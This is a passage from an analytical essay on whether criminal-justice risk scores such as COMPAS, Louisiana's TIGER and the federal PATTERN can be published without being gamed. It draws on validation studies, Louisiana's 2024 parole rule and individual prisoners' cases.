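Dressel and Farid fitted the two-input formula to 80% of the records and tested it on the other 20%, over many random splits. Equivant was therefore wrong to object in its reply that they had probably developed and tested it on the same data, which can make a formula look better than it is. A formula with only two inputs also has little room to fit accidents of the data. Still, every record came from one county, so the company was right that the formula lacked an outside test. The company also welcomed the near-tie as a sign that COMPAS predicts well. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't justify keeping COMPAS's formula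 secret if a public one does as well.

The file also contained the 998 extra reoffenders that Barenstein later found. The error affected both formulas, so the comparison between them may still hold, but the percentages are unreliable. In the corrected data, about 36% of people reoffended, so predicting that nobody would reoffend would be right 64% of the time. COMPAS was right about 66% of the time. Comparing these two figures understates the value of COMPAS, because a blanket prediction doesn't help a judge decide who is riskier. But it shows how little accuracy secrecy would protect in a formula of this kind.

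Dressel and Farid also asked people recruited online to predict who would reoffend, based on 50 short descriptions of defendants. Individuals did slightly worse than COMPAS, while groups of 20 did about as well. Holsinger and colleagues argue that the set-up inflated the participants' accuracy, because the descriptions contained only facts relevant to risk and participants learned after every answer whether they were right. They are probably correct, since real judges have to sort through irrelevant information and seldom learn what happened next. For a designer, though, it is encouraging that untrained people predicted this well from a short list of relevant facts.

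Their other objection matters more for the design of a public tool. Few of the changeable facts that COMPAS collects affect its risk score, so finding that a two-input formula is equally accurate doesn't show that such facts are useless. A tool with well-checked information about work, drugs and treatment might predict better than both. Holsinger and colleagues also want officers to track these facts because, unlike age and number of convictions, they show what help a person needs.

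### TIGER and the facts nobody can change

People can't fake or improve most official records because the records describe the past. Louisiana's experience shows how this can affect a prisoner.

The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) developed Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry (TIGER) with a $1.75 million federal grant. LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021) says that TIGER was at least 80% accurate, compared with 62% for the 13-question tool it replaced. LSU doesn't define accuracy. If it means the share of correct predictions, the old tool was hardly better than predicting that nobody would return to prison, since about 42% of people did within five years.

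In 2024 Louisiana made a low-risk rating a condition of parole. According to the state legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 11 (SB 5)* (2024), a prisoner must also have gone three years without a major disciplinary offence, finished 100 hours of pre-release classes if his prison offers them, and completed a course such as literacy or job training. The law therefore counts what prisoners do to improve themselves, but meeting these conditions can't make up for a bad score.

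TIGER scores are based mostly on a person's past. According to ProPublica, the items include crimes, work history, age at first arrest, marijuana convictions and earlier parole revocations, but none covers efforts to reform in prison. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings in 2025, though not all of them would otherwise have been eligible for parole. Experts told ProPublica that no other state uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from parole.

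One of the 13,000 was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair who was serving 20 years on drug charges. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment, as the parole board had asked. Two months before his hearing, the prison told him his moderate score made him ineligible. Part of the reason was an old parole violation for drinking and breaking curfew. He said officials had told him nothing could change the score, and that prisoners had no idea how it worked.

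The risk of gaming is almost no reason to keep TIGER secret, because the state already holds the records behind most of its items. Work history is the most likely exception. But publishing the weights would help Alexander only if his file contained a mistake. Otherwise he would learn exactly why he couldn't have a hearing and that he couldn't change the decision.

Keith Nordyke, one of TIGER's creators, told ProPublica that its purpose was to direct counselling and training to the people most likely to reoffend. The tool had also informed parole decisions since 2018, and LSU promoted that use. Until 2024, the board could grant parole despite the score. In 2021 it unanimously paroled Alonzo Allen, who had the same score as Alexander and a similar record, after his warden praised his work in prison. When ProPublica interviewed him, Allen had stayed sober and worked as a truck driver for nearly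 four years. One success doesn't prove the score wrong, since many people rated moderate risk never reoffend, but the warden's praise is the kind of evidence that the board can no longer hear.

Parole has become much rarer since then. In the two years before Governor Jeff Landry took office in January 2024, the board held 1,785 hearings and paroled 858 people, according to a later ProPublica analysis. In his first two years, it held 714 and paroled 185. If the board had kept approving the same share of cases, it would have paroled about 343 people. By this rough calculation, fewer hearings explain about three-quarters of the drop, and the board's lower approval rate explains the rest.

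Hearings also fell for reasons other than the score rule. The law lengthened the clean disciplinary record that prisoners need from one year to three, and earlier reforms had already released many of the people who were easiest to parole. But in the first four and a half months of the new law, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of the score. That figure probably understates the effect, because prisoners with the wrong rating would later never have received a hearing date. The Louisiana Board of Pardons & Committee on Parole's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) shows a partial recovery, from 71 releases in 2024 to 114 in 2025. It also attributes the decline to a larger share of people convicted of violent crimes in the prison population.

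The same report describes a new programme for prisoners whose scores bar them from a parole hearing but who will by law be released early anyway for good behaviour. The board now reviews their files to decide what supervision they need.

Lawmakers have kept the rule. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act No. 158* (2025) created a new route to parole for non-citizens facing deportation, and a low-risk rating isn't among its listed conditions. A 2026 law made minor changes to the parole rules and kept the low-risk requirement for specified groups, according to PolicyRisk's *Louisiana HB 280* (2026). Sonja Starr, a law professor, told ProPublica that the rule may violate the constitutional ban on increasing a punishment retroactively, because courts have traditionally treated the chance of parole as part of a sentence. Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara's *Louisiana's Tough-on-Crime Policies* (2026)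 reports that the Crime and Justice Institute, a research group, expects the rollback of parole to double the state's prison population by 2034. That forecast also reflects the state's abolition of parole for nearly everyone who commits a crime after 1 August 2024, so the score accounts for only part of the projected increase.

### PATTERN and points for programmes

PATTERN, the federal prison tool, lowers a prisoner's score for completed programmes and good conduct. According to *Tailoring to a mandate* (2022), government researchers built it from the records of 222,970 people who left federal prison between 2009 and 2015. It has separate scales for men and women and sorts prisoners into four risk levels. Age and criminal record carry the most points.

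An invented scale of the same general shape shows how published points might guide a prisoner. Dylan, aged 25, needs 40 points or fewer to count as low risk. He has 30 points for his age, 24 for his record and 8 for recent misconduct, a total of 62. He can lose up to 10 points by completing programmes and all 8 misconduct points by keeping out of trouble for three years, which would bring him down to 44. When he turns 30, his age points drop from 30 to 22, and his total falls to 36. Dylan can see that the effort is worthwhile if he also waits. A prisoner of the same age with 40 points for his record would see that he could not become low risk for many years, however many programmes he completed, and might not try.

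Publishing PATTERN has changed the tool itself as well as prisoners' incentives. The government released the first version in July 2019 and invited comments. *The First Step Act of 2018* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2020) reports that, in response, the department removed age at first arrest or conviction and voluntary surrender to prison, which critics thought would disadvantage minority prisoners. It also added credit for time without a disciplinary offence.

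Official reviewers also found discrepancies in how the tool measured some items. They corrected the measures and estimated new weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2021 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2021) presents the new version, 1.3, with its new points and risk levels. Publishing the points probably couldn't have exposed these discrepancies, because an outsider can add up a scoresheet without knowing whether the prison system counted the entries correctly. Reviewers found them because the law required an annual review by someone with access to the records.

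The 2021 review also tested whether the same score meant the same thing for each racial group. The scales for general reoffending overpredicted it for some groups of Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners, who reoffended less often than white prisoners with the same scores. Some of the scales for violent reoffending erred in the other direction. Revision hasn't ended concern about unequal treatment in the wider system. *Six Years of the First Step Act* (Resch, 2026) describes federal prison data for 2024 as a mixed picture, with progress on treatment but persistent disparities.

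Overall, PATTERN seems to predict well for a public tool. Version 1.3 ranked a person who reoffended above one who didn't 75% to 79% of the time. Equivant, which develops COMPAS, describes 70% as the increasingly accepted standard for such tools. The comparison with COMPAS is loose, because ranking people by risk is easier in a population that includes both young repeat offenders and elderly first offenders.

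But these results can't show whether prisoners have gamed PATTERN. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* tested the tool on people who left prison in the 2019 fiscal year. That year ended in September 2019, about ten weeks after the government first published the tool, so almost everyone in the sample had left prison before they could have enrolled in a course to lower a PATTERN score. A fair test would compare the tool's accuracy for the 2019 group with its accuracy for people who had known how the tool assigns points for years before their release.

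### Do the programmes lower risk or only the score?

The gaming argument would apply to PATTERN if prisoners completed courses that lowered their scores without changing their risk. PATTERN counts how many programmes a prisoner has finished, which could encourage him to take several short courses instead of one long one that would do him more good.

The annual reviews examine "dynamic validity", which is whether changes in a person's score go with changes in their chance of reoffending. People who moved to a lower risk level during their sentence were generally less likely to reoffend. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show that the programmes were responsible, because scores and risk both fall with age. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* therefore measured how much of the change came from ageing. Even after removing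 that part, reviewers would still have to allow for motivation, because prisoners who sign up for courses may already have decided to change.

When a prison course has more applicants than places, the prison system could allocate places by lottery, then compare reoffending after release between applicants who got a place and those who didn't. If both groups reoffended equally often, completing the course should earn no points. Holsinger and colleagues cite studies in which probation officers reduced reoffending by identifying problems such as addiction and responding with suitable help. These studies support the idea behind PATTERN's credits but don't show that any particular prison course works.

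Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn (2025) published an academic version of the same tests of accuracy, change and racial neutrality in *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment*. The government also hired Labrecque and Hester as the consultants for the annual reviews, so it would be useful for researchers without that connection to repeat the work.

### Which items a published tool can hold

The best items for a published tool describe recent conduct and come from records that other people keep. For example, a prisoner can't easily fake the time since his last disciplinary offence, because officers write the reports, but he can increase it by staying out of trouble. The PSA similarly gives recent missed court dates more weight than old ones. If TIGER had discounted old parole violations in this way, Alexander's might have stopped counting decades ago.

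| Item | Can someone fake it after reading the formula? | Can he improve it? | How a published tool could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent arrests, missed court dates or prison misconduct, from records | Hardly ever | Yes, over time | Count it, and let its weight fade |
| Old convictions, age at first arrest | Hardly ever | No | Count it sparingly, and never as an automatic bar |
| Current age | Hardly ever | No, but it changes | Count it, and say how much |
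| Completed programmes | No, but he can attend without effort | Yes, if there are places | Give points only to courses that reduce reoffending |
| Job or address | Yes, unless someone checks | Yes | Count it when records or a reliable person confirm it |
| Drug use | Yes, unless there are tests | Yes | Rely on repeated tests, not on answers |
| Attitudes and feelings | Yes | Yes, but nobody can confirm it | Use it to plan treatment, outside the score |

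The rows for jobs and drug use mean more work for officers. A county that can't afford the checks should leave those items out, since people can gain by lying about an unchecked item whether or not the weights are public. The LSI-R would lose more under the last row than any other tool described here, because attitudes, companions and family life make up a large part of its score.

An agency can also encourage good behaviour without including it in the risk score. Federal law gives prisoners ten days of credit for every 30 days they spend in approved programmes, in addition to any effect on their PATTERN points, although prisoners generally need a low enough risk level to use the credit. A parole board could consider completed programmes separately from the score, as Louisiana's did for Alonzo Allen. The formula could then use only facts that are hard to fake, and prisoners who had changed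 could still show it.
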